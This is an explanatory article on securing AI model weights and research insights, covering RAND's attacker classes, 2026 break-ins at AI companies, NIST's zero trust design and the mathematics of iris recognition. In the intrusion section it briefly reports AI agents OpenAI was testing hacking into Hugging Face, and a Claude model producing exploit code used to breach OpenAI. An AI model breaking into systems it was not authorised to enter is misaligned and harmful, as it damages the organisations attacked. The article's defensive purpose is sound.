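# Zero trust and biometric access control for sensitive AI systems, and how backdoors defeat them

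## What is being protected, and from whom

Access control determines who may enter a room, open a file or run a program. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need a lot of it because foreign governments and criminals want what those companies hold. Under zero trust, one approach to access control, the system evaluates each request on current evidence and does not trust it more for coming from inside the company's network. Biometric recognition, which compares a person's eye, palm, finger or face with a stored record, can supply part of that evidence. Both work only if nobody can get in without passing the check. A backdoor is a way around a security control, deliberately added or left in place by someone with influence over the control's design. Anyone who knows about the backdoor can bypass even a very good check.

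### The assets

An AI developer's most sensitive asset is usually the file containing its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. RAND, a nonprofit American research organization, devoted *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) to them, largely because they are so expensive to produce. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying for that training or repeating the data collection and research behind it. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

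A company can cancel a lost password and issue another, but it cannot recall or cancel a stolen copy of a model's weights. The copy runs on any suitable hardware, out of the developer's sight, and whoever holds it can retrain the model to drop its refusals and give perfect copies to others. RAND counted at least one model, and arguably two, that ranked among the most capable of their time and had leaked irreversibly by 2024; the press reports it cites concern a Meta language model and one from the French company Mistral. Defenders have one advantage in the size of the files. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or beats the best of its day, take up terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice and slow down than the transfer of a short document.

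Research code and algorithmic insights are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others fit in a few sentences. Participants in the RAND workshop thought an overheard phone call could leak an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models.

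The two thefts also differ in what the thief gains. A thief can use stolen weights immediately but gets only one model. A stolen insight is of little direct use without chips, data and engineers, but a thief who has them can apply it to many models.

Developers also run internal models that the public cannot reach, some without the refusals and filters of a released product. An intruder who gains access to one can question it for as long as the access lasts, without having to steal anything. RAND therefore includes the research environment and internal deployment, along with the public service, among the settings in which a developer has to protect a model.

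### One employee, one door, one file

Suppose an engineer needs a file of test results stored on a computer in a locked laboratory. At the door, she holds a badge to a reader and types a PIN, and the lock system finds that both match its records. This step is authentication, which means checking that someone or something is who or what it claims to be. The system then looks up whether she may enter this room at this hour. This step is authorization, which means deciding what an authenticated person or program may do. The system can identify her correctly and still keep the door locked if she belongs to another project.

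Inside, the computer repeats the same two steps with finer-grained permissions. The file system may let her read the results but not change them, or query a model but not open its weights. Programs also request files, including AI agents that act on a person's behalf, and each needs an identity and a set of permissions, just as she does.

An authentication factor is a kind of proof of identity. There are three kinds: something a person knows, such as a PIN; something she has, such as a badge; and something she is, such as her palm, read by a scanner. Multifactor authentication requires proofs of different kinds, so a PIN plus a password does not qualify. Someone who talks her out of one can probably talk her out of the other, whereas getting both the PIN and the badge takes a deception and a theft. A palm is harder to lend or lose than a PIN or a badge, which is much of the case for biometrics.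 None of the three factors shows what she plans to do once she is in.

### Attackers and their routes

RAND sorted attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by the size of the operation they can mount. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system able to withstand it. The budget given for each class is the maximum for a single operation.

| Class | Typical operation | Budget | Who this includes | Matching security level |
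|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far less money but real access | $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
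| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of these top-priority operations |

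RAND deliberately used weaker wording to define the top security level, SL5, because it believed in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. Each level has a list of controls, from ordinary multifactor login at the bottom to a completely isolated network at the top.

RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because robust defense against either takes a comparable investment. A disgruntled employee has far less than a million dollars, but his access makes up for it. A company that stops at SL2 has therefore not planned for attacks by its own staff, and RAND names insiders as one of the biggest risks at that level.

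The study also lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. Two are what most people picture as hacking: running unauthorized code on a machine, and obtaining existing credentials by trickery, guesswork or luck. A third is specific to AI and includes reconstructing a model from its answers. Others include eavesdropping and other unusual access to data or networks, physical entry (including a military takeover), attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence work such as bribery and extortion.

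The remaining two categories concern access control most directly. An attacker *undermines* the access control system when the check still runs but gives the result the attacker wants. RAND lists four ways of doing this: weaknesses in the encryption or authentication, bugs in the system's code, possession of secret material that a protocol depends on, and intentional backdoors. An attacker *bypasses* the system when the proper check never runs. This can happen through a misconfigured permission, a less protected second copy of the weights, or an alternative login route with weaker rules. In the engineer's laboratory, undermining means that the palm reader accepts a stranger, and bypassing means that the stranger finds the same file on an unlocked laptop in the corridor. A better palm reader may help prevent the first but would not protect the file on the laptop.

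RAND's estimates of which attacker can do what rest on expert judgment, including interviews with 32 specialists. The experts considered how likely a single operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. In RAND's summary, for example, an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and the most capable state more than 80 percent. These figures are rounded opinions rather than measured frequencies. Opinions varied relatively little on digital attacks, including both access-control categories, but a great deal on physical intrusion and human intelligence. The experts also disagreed widely about the top security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Any error in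 the estimates is probably on the low side, since many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Intrusions and insiders at AI companies

By late 2026, there were public cases as well as the experts' estimates. Reuters collected several in a November 2026 report carried by The Indian Express. They involved both intruders who had to obtain valid access and people who already had it.

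In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. About two weeks later, three researchers at the security startup Hacktron AI, who had no valid access to OpenAI's systems, broke into them. They started with a bug in the way Discourse, the third-party software behind OpenAI's community forum, processed certain image files. According to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal story, they asked Claude Opus 4.8, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to write code that would exploit the bug. The code did not work, but Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had found a way to exploit the bug. The attack gave the researchers access to the forum's server and to users' authentication tokens, strings of characters that stand in for a fresh login. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT.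 Some belonged to OpenAI employees, and through an employee's account the researchers reached the company's private code repository, where they proposed a harmless edit as proof.

In RAND's terms, the chain began with unauthorized code, moved to stolen credentials and ended in something close to a bypass, because a forum token should never have given access to the code. The researchers did not have to get past OpenAI's own login. OpenAI thanked them, narrowed what forum tokens can do and revoked the affected ones. Its review found "limited reads" of repository metadata and code changes. The researchers say they neither read nor downloaded private source code, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 bounty, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack* reports. Three people working for a couple of days look much more like OC2 than like a state. RAND had warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change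 substantially over time, and in this case a model release changed it overnight.

An intruder without valid access also got into Anthropic's systems in October. Cathedral Systems, a startup that works on cyber operations for the US military and government, first had human researchers try for a few days without success. Its AI agents then found a way in within 12 hours, through flaws in third-party business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral said it had reached channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic confirmed an intrusion but said it reached only a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners, but no source code or weights. It said that its monitoring had flagged some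 of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it shut off the access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, by not disclosing everything it had done.

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company stored most of its code in a single repository, a "monorepo", and that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The problem was overly broad authorization rather than weak authentication, so these people needed no exploit. The amount of material in the repository may once have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now search through that much. OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains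 neither all of its code nor the weights. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April, blamed competition, which he thinks keeps AI leaders from giving up speed for security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one of Reuters' sources said it moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work in August.

Ding, the former Google employee whom a San Francisco jury convicted in January 2026, was also an insider. The Justice Department said in March 2024 that he had moved trade secrets from Google's network to his personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China. Reuters reported that he took thousands of pages. He would have passed a stricter identity check, because he was who he claimed to be.

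Abdulrahman Alfozan falls between the outsiders and the insiders. He was an engineer at OpenAI, with an employee's access to its offices and internal tools, but he had no authority to enter the executive conference room or join meetings there. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind the room's television. OpenAI staff found it around September 30, 2026, and federal agents arrested him on October 9. The FBI's account, in The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI*, adds that he had used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the whereabouts of executives, which would not have required a break-in.

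The charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* notes that the complaint does not allege spying. Prosecutors do cite the engineer's frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and they leave open whether he meant to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both. A judge ordered him held as a flight risk on October 19. Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, reported that he was out on bond by November 25 and that his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data, according to The Western Journal's *FBI Says Saudi OpenAI Employee Bugged Company to Spy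 on Top Executives* (2026). That is reassuring about the stored data, but less so about research insights, because executives discussed proprietary research in the room he is accused of bugging.

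## How a zero trust system decides on a request

### The trusted inside

Organizations used to guard their computer networks mainly at the edge. A firewall filtered traffic between the organization's network and the internet. Employees working elsewhere logged in through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that puts a remote laptop on the organization's network. Once a person or machine was inside, the organization trusted it and gave it broad access.

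Suppose an intruder tricks a salesman into revealing his VPN login. The firewall admits the intruder as if he were the salesman working from home, and does not check him again. He can then explore the network, because the machines inside it accept connections from one another. He finds a file server with an unpatched flaw and, on that server, an administrator's password saved in a script. He uses the password to log in to the machines that hold the company's research.

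Security specialists call this lateral movement. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) counts it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. This text, Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the usual reference for how zero trust works. It compares the inside of a guarded network to an airport's boarding area, where passengers, crew and airport employees move around and are all trusted because they passed the same checkpoint.

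The old design also checks too rarely. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) points out that a session often continues long after the first check, which gives an intruder ample time to copy or alter data. And many companies no longer have much of an internal network to guard, since their staff work from home and their data sit on rented cloud computers.

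The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, publicized an alternative called de-perimeterization in 2004. It wanted companies to stop trusting machines based on their network location and relying on one fixed defense around a large area. John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the term "zero trust". Google applied the idea to its own staff with BeyondCorp, a system that bases access on the person and the device and lets employees work from any network without a VPN.

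### Seven tenets

In NIST's definition, zero trust aims to "minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the defender regards as already compromised. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions that the task needs. Rose and colleagues break the idea down into seven tenets, which in plain words are these:

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect. That covers cloud services and may cover an employee's own phone.
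2. The company secures all communication, wherever it happens. A request from a desk at headquarters has to meet the same requirements as one from a café.
3. Permission covers one resource for one session. Being allowed to open the calendar does not allow anyone to open the code.
4. The policy is dynamic. It takes account of the current state of the person, program and device, and sometimes of behavior, time, place and attacks in progress.
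5. The company monitors the condition of all its devices and trusts none of them automatically. It may refuse a laptop with a known flaw.
6. Authentication and authorization come before access and continue during it.
7. The company collects as much information as it can about its devices, network and traffic, and uses it to improve its policies.

The tenets are an ideal, and NIST expects few organizations to carry out all of them fully. They are also less strict than the slogan "never trust, always verify" suggests. Under the third tenet, for example, a system may rely on a check made "sometime recently" instead of repeating it for every transaction. The tenets also do not fit a service open to anonymous visitors, because a company cannot inspect those visitors' devices.

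If OpenAI had applied the third tenet, the stolen forum tokens used in the summer 2026 break-in would have given access only to the forum.

### The engine, the administrator and the gate

A zero trust system separates making an access decision from carrying it out. The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource, and it opens, monitors and closes connections on instructions from the policy decision point. NIST divides the decision point into two components. The policy engine evaluates the evidence against the company's policy and grants, refuses or revokes access. The policy administrator carries out that decision: it issues any credential the session needs and sends the enforcement point the command to open or close the connection.

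The analyst firm KuppingerCole's *A Look at NIST’s Zero Trust Architecture* argues that dividing the decision point into two parts adds no value and can cause confusion. Some products do combine the parts. The division is still useful for thinking about attacks, because a corrupted engine makes the wrong decision, while a corrupted administrator can open a path that the engine refused.

These components communicate over a control plane, a set of connections separate from the data plane that carries the company's ordinary work. Only the enforcement point handles traffic on both planes, so an employee's laptop cannot contact the policy engine directly. The protected resource accepts only connections that the enforcement point has set up, so an intruder who scans the network may not discover that the resource exists. This protection works only if there is no other route to the resource, a requirement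 that security engineers call complete mediation.

The enforcement point can take several forms. A company that manages all its laptops can install a software agent on each one and put a gateway in front of each resource. A web portal requires no software on the laptop, which suits contractors and personal devices, but the company can examine a device only while it is connected. The company can also run approved programs in a sealed compartment on the device and refuse requests from anything outside it, which offers some protection if the rest of the machine is infected.

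### A researcher asks for a checkpoint

For example, a researcher might want to load a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in training. Her company uses agents and gateways. The storage server had to prove its identity and pass a health check before it could join the system, and it must keep doing both while it is online.

At 2:30 p.m. the agent on her laptop forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine draws on several sources of evidence.

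| Question | Where the answer comes from | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | Identity management system and login check | Her account, with a PIN and a badge |
| On what device? | Device-monitoring system and company certificates | A company laptop with current patches |
| What is her role? | Identity records and access policies | A member of this model's project, who may load checkpoints but not change them |
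| Is this normal for her? | Activity logs | Yes, she loads about two a week |
| When and where? | Details of the request | During working hours, at the main office |
| How sensitive is the file? | Requirements set for the resource | Top category: two factors and a company laptop |
| Is there a known threat? | Threat intelligence feeds | No warning matches the laptop or its traffic |

The engine approves the request and logs its decision. The administrator sends the agent and the gateway what they need to find and authenticate each other, such as a network address and a session key. The two then connect, and the transfer of the encrypted checkpoint begins. She may read only this checkpoint, and only during this session. If she wants a different model, the engine has to decide again.

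At 3:10 p.m. the laptop's malware protection stops running. The monitoring system reports the change, and the engine revokes its approval because the laptop no longer meets a condition for access. The administrator signals the gateway, which closes the connection. The researcher's identity and project membership haven't changed, but they are no longer enough for access. She can request access again once she has fixed the laptop.

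Borchert and colleagues include both the cutoff and the second attempt among the scenarios for their laboratory systems. Other scenarios go further. In one, a user who tries to open something forbidden loses the sessions she already has elsewhere. In another, the company blocks a user's access to the public internet while she has highly classified data open. That rule would be useful for model weights, since a thief has to get them out as well as reach them.

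Revoking access cannot recover data that an intruder has already taken, so the possible loss depends on how often the system checks. If it checks every ten minutes and the connection carries one gigabyte a second, an intruder can take 600 gigabytes between checks. A system that reacts immediately to a device's report can reduce this loss, provided that the report is accurate. An intruder who steals a live session instead of a password also benefits from the interval, because he can use the real user's approval until the next check.

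### Rules and scores

The engine can turn its evidence into a decision in two ways. A rule-based system (NIST calls it criteria-based) sets conditions for each resource and refuses any request that fails one of them. A score-based system gives points for each kind of evidence, adds them up and grants access if the total exceeds the resource's threshold.

In this invented example, loading a checkpoint requires a score above 80, and reading test results requires a score above 60. The rule-based alternative for the checkpoint requires a two-factor login, a company laptop with every patch installed, and a request during working hours. The researcher belongs to the right project in every case.

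| Request | Identity (max. 35) | Device (max. 30) | Recent behavior (max. 25) | Time and place (max. 10) | Total | By rules | By score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary afternoon | 35 | 30 | 25 | 10 | 100 | Allow | Allow |
| Laptop is one patch behind | 35 | 15 | 25 | 10 | 85 | Refuse | Allow |
| Laptop is current, but she has copied ten times her usual number of files today | 35 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 75 | Allow | Refuse |

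The rules deny her access over one missing patch, which may be annoying but is predictable. They also allow the third request, because none of them covers copying. The score does reflect the copying, but at 75 it is still above 60, so she can keep reading test results while someone investigates.

The trouble with a score is that good evidence of one kind can make up for bad evidence of another. If a thief had her complete login but used his own laptop, he might get 35 points for identity, none for the device and full marks for the rest. His total of 70 would be too low for the checkpoint but enough for the test results. A company can avoid this by making a few conditions mandatory and scoring the others. The score also depends on weights that an administrator or a vendor chose, so 85 does not mean an 85 percent chance that the request is genuine.

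Rose and colleagues also distinguish between singular decisions, which treat each request separately, and contextual decisions, which consider the person's recent activity. Their example is a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. If she suddenly opens more than 100, a contextual system can raise an alert, but a singular one may not, because each request is permitted on its own. NIST prefers contextual decisions where the equipment allows them. They work less well when theft would resemble someone's normal work, since a researcher who loads checkpoints every week can load one more without standing out.

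Either kind of system needs a tuning period, during which it will refuse some requests it should have approved. Repeatedly asking people to verify their identity for routine work annoys them, and NIST warns that this "security fatigue" can hurt productivity.

### Small segments and narrow permissions

An enforcement point cannot control what happens behind it. If the enforcement point is a single gateway in front of a data center with 200 machines, an intruder who gets through can try to reach all of them, much as in the old perimeter design. NIST therefore wants the gateway as close to the resource as possible, with as few other resources as possible behind it.

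Dividing a network in this way is called microsegmentation. If the company splits its 200 machines into 40 segments of five, an intruder who takes over one machine can reach four others without passing through another gateway. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes the aim as a smaller "blast area". Older networks were also divided, but administrators wrote fixed rules about which network addresses could connect to which. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) recommends a newer form, in which the enforcement points also consider who is connecting and under what circumstances, refuse connections by default, and keep checking that each connection is still necessary.

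An organization has to find out which connections its work depends on before it can block the rest. CISA's plan therefore starts with choosing what to isolate and tracing its dependencies, then moves to writing and deploying the rules. Some old systems cannot work with a gateway of their own. A company can put a group of them behind a shared gateway, but that gateway may not be able to protect each system individually, and users may see resources they have no right to open.

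Segmentation limits which machines an intruder can reach, and least privilege limits what he can do with an account once he reaches them. A company needs both. For example, a gateway in front of OpenAI's monorepo would keep strangers out but would not limit what admitted users could read. To limit that, OpenAI would have to divide the repository or set separate permissions inside it.

Borchert and colleagues write that access to one resource will give an intruder no advantage in reaching others nearby. This is true only if the resources are separate. A password saved in a file or a token that works on two services connects them, even if the network map shows no connection.

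### From manual permissions to automatic ones

Few organizations can replace everything at once, and NIST expects most to run a mixture of zero trust and older systems indefinitely. CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) lets them measure their progress in five areas, which it calls pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. In each, an organization starts at a traditional stage and moves through three more.

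The stages differ in what happens when the researcher changes projects. At the Traditional stage, an administrator set her permissions by hand when she arrived, and she may well keep them after leaving her old project. At the Initial stage, the company has begun to automate this work and makes some adjustments to her permissions after she starts. At the Advanced stage, her permissions change with assessments of risk, and the identity, device and data systems coordinate with one another. At the Optimal stage, she gets only the access she needs for a task, when she needs it, and the policy adjusts automatically to what the systems detect. A company can be Advanced in identity and still Traditional in data, which would leave an AI developer with strong login checks but weak protection for its data.

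A presidential order of May 2021 told US civilian agencies to plan for zero trust, and a White House memorandum of January 2022 gave them until the end of fiscal year 2024 to meet specific goals. CISA warned that the move to zero trust could take years and would often cost more at first. It published its introductory guide to planning microsegmentation in July 2025, ten months after the deadline.

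The military's more detailed program has 152 activities, according to FedTech's *Zero-Trust Implementation* (2026), with 91 needed to reach a "target" level and another 61 to reach an "advanced" one. In January 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) published instructions for the first 91. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) tells organizations to "assume breach" and to authenticate every user, device and application continuously. Help Net Security's *Where NSA zero trust guidance aligns with enterprise reality* reports 36 activities in Phase One and 41 in Phase Two, which leaves 14 for the initial Discovery Phase. Two more phases are meant to cover the advanced level, but NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) does not list them in the current set. Organizations can adapt the order to their circumstances.

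Figures on wider adoption come mostly from companies that sell security products. Qnext's *NIST SP 1800-35* cites a 2024 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 63 percent of organizations worldwide had partially implemented zero trust, which can mean as little as replacing a VPN. Zero Networks' *Implementing Zero Trust* (2026) reports that 88 percent of chief information security officers ran into significant challenges. Both sellers have a reason to stress how much work remains, and neither figure measures whether break-ins became rarer.

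### What NIST found when it built the systems

NIST ran the most detailed public test. Its staff worked with 24 technology companies to build 19 zero trust systems from commercial products, and Borchert and colleagues published the finished guide in June 2025. The laboratory simulated four companies, a branch office and a coffee shop. The team used software that imitates attackers to check whether the controls responded.

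The main difficulty was getting products from different companies to work together. Two of the earliest systems could check the user and her laptop, both at the start of a session and during it, but could not check the machine that held the file. In a later system, Microsoft's device manager could notify Forescout's software that a laptop had failed a check, but Forescout's software could not send back the faults it detected first. Microsoft's login service could therefore keep admitting a device that Forescout's software had already found unsafe.

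Large installations often have several decision points, which have typically not shared information with each other. One might have a record that the researcher's laptop was out of date and another a record of unusual activity on her account, but neither could combine the two. Each has also kept its own policies, which makes it hard to tell what the company's policy as a whole allows and easier to miss a forgotten permission.

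These findings help show whether zero trust systems work as designed, but not how much they improve security. NIST's scenarios test, for example, whether a system ends a session when a device fails a check. They do not compare how much data was lost by companies that adopted zero trust and by similar companies that kept the old design. In 2020 Rose and colleagues wrote that measures of success over older strategies still had to be developed, and that nobody had rigorously examined how people behave under a full system. The 2025 guide calls zero trust effective against internal and external threats but reports no such comparison.

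The case for zero trust therefore rests mostly on how it works. An intruder with fewer open paths should find it harder to move around, and a session that ends early should expose less. This reasoning is very likely right in general, but a company can't use it to claim that zero trust cuts its risk by half, or by any other specific amount.

### Attacks on the zero trust system itself

Rose and colleagues also list threats that remain, or take a new form, under zero trust, including stolen credentials. An intruder who takes over the salesman's account should no longer be able to reach the research machines, so he has reason to target the researcher's account instead. With her credentials and her company laptop, he can open whatever she can. Multifactor login makes this harder, though NIST expects attackers to respond by tricking people into giving up the extra factor too. Passkeys, which sign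 only for the genuine site, are meant to prevent this.

A malicious insider has even less to overcome. Zero trust limits his access to what his job requires, which is an improvement over a network that trusts everyone inside it. If his job requires access to the model weights, the remaining defense is to detect unusual use of that access.

The decision depends on what the company can see on its network. Much of the traffic may be encrypted or come from devices the company does not manage, so its tools cannot read the contents. They can still record where the traffic comes from and where it goes, and machine learning can help separate suspicious traffic from ordinary traffic. Attackers have reason to steal this stored data, since it can reveal how the network is laid out. The tool that holds the access policies is also a target because it shows which accounts can open the most valuable files.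 NIST wants the strictest access rules for these systems.

Nothing can connect without the policy administrator's approval, so an attacker can also stop the company's work by cutting off access to the policy administrator. The attacker might flood the decision point or the gateways with traffic, or block one branch office's route to them. A cloud provider can cause the same outage by mistake. Running copies of these components in several places reduces the risk but does not remove it. Letting requests through unchecked during an outage would keep people working, but it would also give intruders a reason to cause one.

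Dependence on suppliers is a related problem, because many products exchange information in formats that one company controls. If that company has a security failure, its customers may have to keep using the faulty product until they have replaced several others or translated all their policies.

Software agents that help run the system create additional security risks. NIST noted in 2020 that organizations were using AI to manage network security, sometimes in place of a human administrator, and that how such an agent should prove its identity was an open question. An agent may need only an API key, a string of characters that identifies a program, where a person would need two authentication factors. An attacker could steal the key or trick the agent into granting him access that he couldn't get himself.

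The most serious attack is on the access decision. An administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules can add a permission, deliberately or by mistake, and an intruder who controls the policy administrator can open a connection for a device that the engine would have refused. The gateways then allow the access. Because the intruder's session looks like any other approved session in the access log, NIST also asks companies to log and audit configuration changes.

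## How a body measurement becomes a yes or a no

The researcher who wanted to load a checkpoint proved her identity with a PIN and a badge. Suppose her company replaces the PIN with an iris camera, which photographs the colored ring around her pupil. The policy engine still receives either "match" or "no match", but that result now depends on a statistical judgment.

A password check is exact, so the system accepts a user only if she types every character correctly. But two photographs of the same eye usually differ a little, because she has tilted her head or her eyelid covers more of the iris. The software has to decide whether they are similar enough to show the same eye, and sometimes it will be wrong. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), NIST's rules for logging in to government systems, gives this as one reason for allowing only limited use of biometrics.

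### From an eye to a template

Retina, palm and iris readers use different sensors but follow much the same steps. Iris recognition is a good example because its mathematics is unusually well understood. The standard method comes from John Daugman, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, who explained it in *How Iris Recognition Works* (2004).

To enroll the researcher, the company first checks her identity by other means, then photographs her eye and stores a template, a digital summary that it will compare with later photographs. A later match shows only that the eye is the same one that was enrolled, so if an impostor enrolled under her name, the system would keep accepting the impostor.

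At each login, the camera lights her eye with near-infrared light, which brings out texture even in dark brown irises. The software then checks the picture's quality. It can measure the focus of a video frame in 15 milliseconds, and it rejects a picture if the eyelids hide more than half of the iris. Poor pictures cause a large share of the errors. In NIST's ongoing test of iris software, updated in October 2026, leaving out the worst 1 percent of searches reduced missed matches by almost 20 percent. The pictures in those searches presumably showed people blinking, moving or looking away.

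In the next step, feature extraction, the software finds the edges of the pupil, iris and eyelids, then maps the ring onto a standard grid so that pupil size and distance to the camera no longer matter. It applies small wave-shaped filters to many overlapping patches of the grid. For each patch and filter, it records two bits that roughly describe where the light and dark bands fall. This gives an iris code of 2,048 bits, or 256 bytes. A second string of the same length, the mask, marks the bits that eyelashes, reflections or other faults have spoiled.

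Finally, the software calculates how much the new code differs from the template and reports a match if the difference is no larger than a fixed threshold.

A badly blurred picture also produces 2,048 bits, though they come mostly from camera noise. Because the noise is random, the software will probably fail to recognize the researcher, but it is very unlikely to confuse her with someone else. Blurred pictures of faces are more likely to cause that confusion, since different faces look more alike when out of focus.

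### Two errors and a threshold

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between a person and her own template that the system wrongly rejects. At a login, a false match can let in a stranger, and a false non-match keeps out an employee.

A biometric system can fail before it compares anything. A failure to enroll occurs when the system cannot create and store a template for someone entitled to one. A failure to acquire occurs when it cannot get a usable sample, for instance because of bad lighting. These definitions come from international standards and appear in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the testing rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. Such failures can be common. *Ethnicity and Biometric Uniqueness* (Daugman,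 Downing and colleagues, 2023) used iris pictures from two Nigerian universities. Reflections had spoiled nearly all the pictures of people wearing glasses, and 20 percent of the others were too out of focus to use. A vendor who leaves such cases out of the FNMR will report a lower error rate than employees experience.

Vendors may also quote a false accept rate and a false reject rate. These apply to a whole transaction, which can include several attempts, so a buyer cannot compare them directly with an FMR and FNMR for single comparisons.

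The threshold determines how the system trades one error for the other. In an invented example, a palm reader gives each comparison a difference score from 0 to 100. Its maker runs 10,000 comparisons between different people and 10,000 between people and their own templates.

| Highest score accepted | Strangers accepted | FMR | Genuine users refused | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.01% | 500 | 5% |
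| 35 | 20 | 0.2% | 150 | 1.5% |
| 40 | 300 | 3% | 40 | 0.4% |

If employees log in 2,000 times a day, the strictest setting refuses them about 100 times and the loosest about eight, but the loosest is 300 times as likely to accept a stranger. Neither rate means much without the other because, as Daugman points out, a system can avoid all false rejections by accepting everyone. *IREX IV* (Quinn, Grother and Ngan, 2013), from an earlier NIST test, describes the choice as one between security and convenience. A system that guards sensitive information should favor security, while one that admits people to theme park rides can favor convenience.

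A stricter setting makes a system miss more of the people it should recognize, but the size of the increase varies a great deal. In May 2026 NIST published results for an iris program that searched a database of 500,000 people. When it used one eye, the program missed 1.2 percent of enrolled people at a setting where 1 percent of searches for people outside the database wrongly produced a match. At a stricter setting that cut wrong matches to 0.1 percent, it missed 11.3 percent. When it used both eyes, the same change raised the misses only from 0.51 to 0.61 percent.

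### The iris code as a series of coin tosses

The measure of difference between two iris codes is the fractional Hamming distance (HD), the share of bits that disagree:

HD = (usable bits that differ) / (bits usable in both codes)

If 1,500 bits are usable in both codes and 165 of them differ, the distance is 165/1,500, or 0.11. Identical codes have a distance of 0.

*Quick Primer*, a short Cambridge guide to the method, gives an example with eight bits. Code A is 11000100 and code B is 01101110. They differ in four of the eight places, so the distance is 0.5. Because one of the two people may have tilted her head, the software also shifts one code by a step and compares again. Shifting B one place to the left gives 11011100, which differs from A in two places, so the distance falls to 0.25. The software keeps the smallest distance it finds. This helps it recognize a tilted eye, but it also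 makes two unrelated eyes more likely to look alike.

Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so about half of the bits from two unrelated eyes should disagree. In 9.1 million comparisons between different eyes, Daugman found a mean distance (the fraction of bits that disagree) of 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.0317.

If all 2,048 bits were independent, the standard deviation would be only 0.011. Bits within one iris are related, however, because the same furrow can cross several patches. The number of independent coin tosses that would give the observed spread is N = p(1 − p)/σ², where p is the chance of a disagreement and σ is the standard deviation. With p = 0.5 and σ = 0.0317, N is about 249. The probability that exactly m of these 249 tosses are disagreements follows the binomial formula:

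P(m) = N! / (m! (N − m)!) × p^m × (1 − p)^(N − m)

Adding up these probabilities for every m up to a third of N gives the chance that two different eyes disagree in no more than a third of their bits, which is about 1 in 16 million. The software tries seven rotations, though, so the chance of at least one such result is 1 − (1 − 1/16,000,000)^7, or about 1 in 2.3 million. Lowering the threshold slightly makes a false match much less likely. At 0.32, *How Iris Recognition Works* predicts a chance of 1 in 26 million, with all seven rotations included. At that threshold, the software will still declare a match when 480 of 1,500 usable bits disagree.

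NIST later checked such predictions in tests of up to 1.2 trillion comparisons. The results, which Daugman reports in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, are close to the 2004 predictions.

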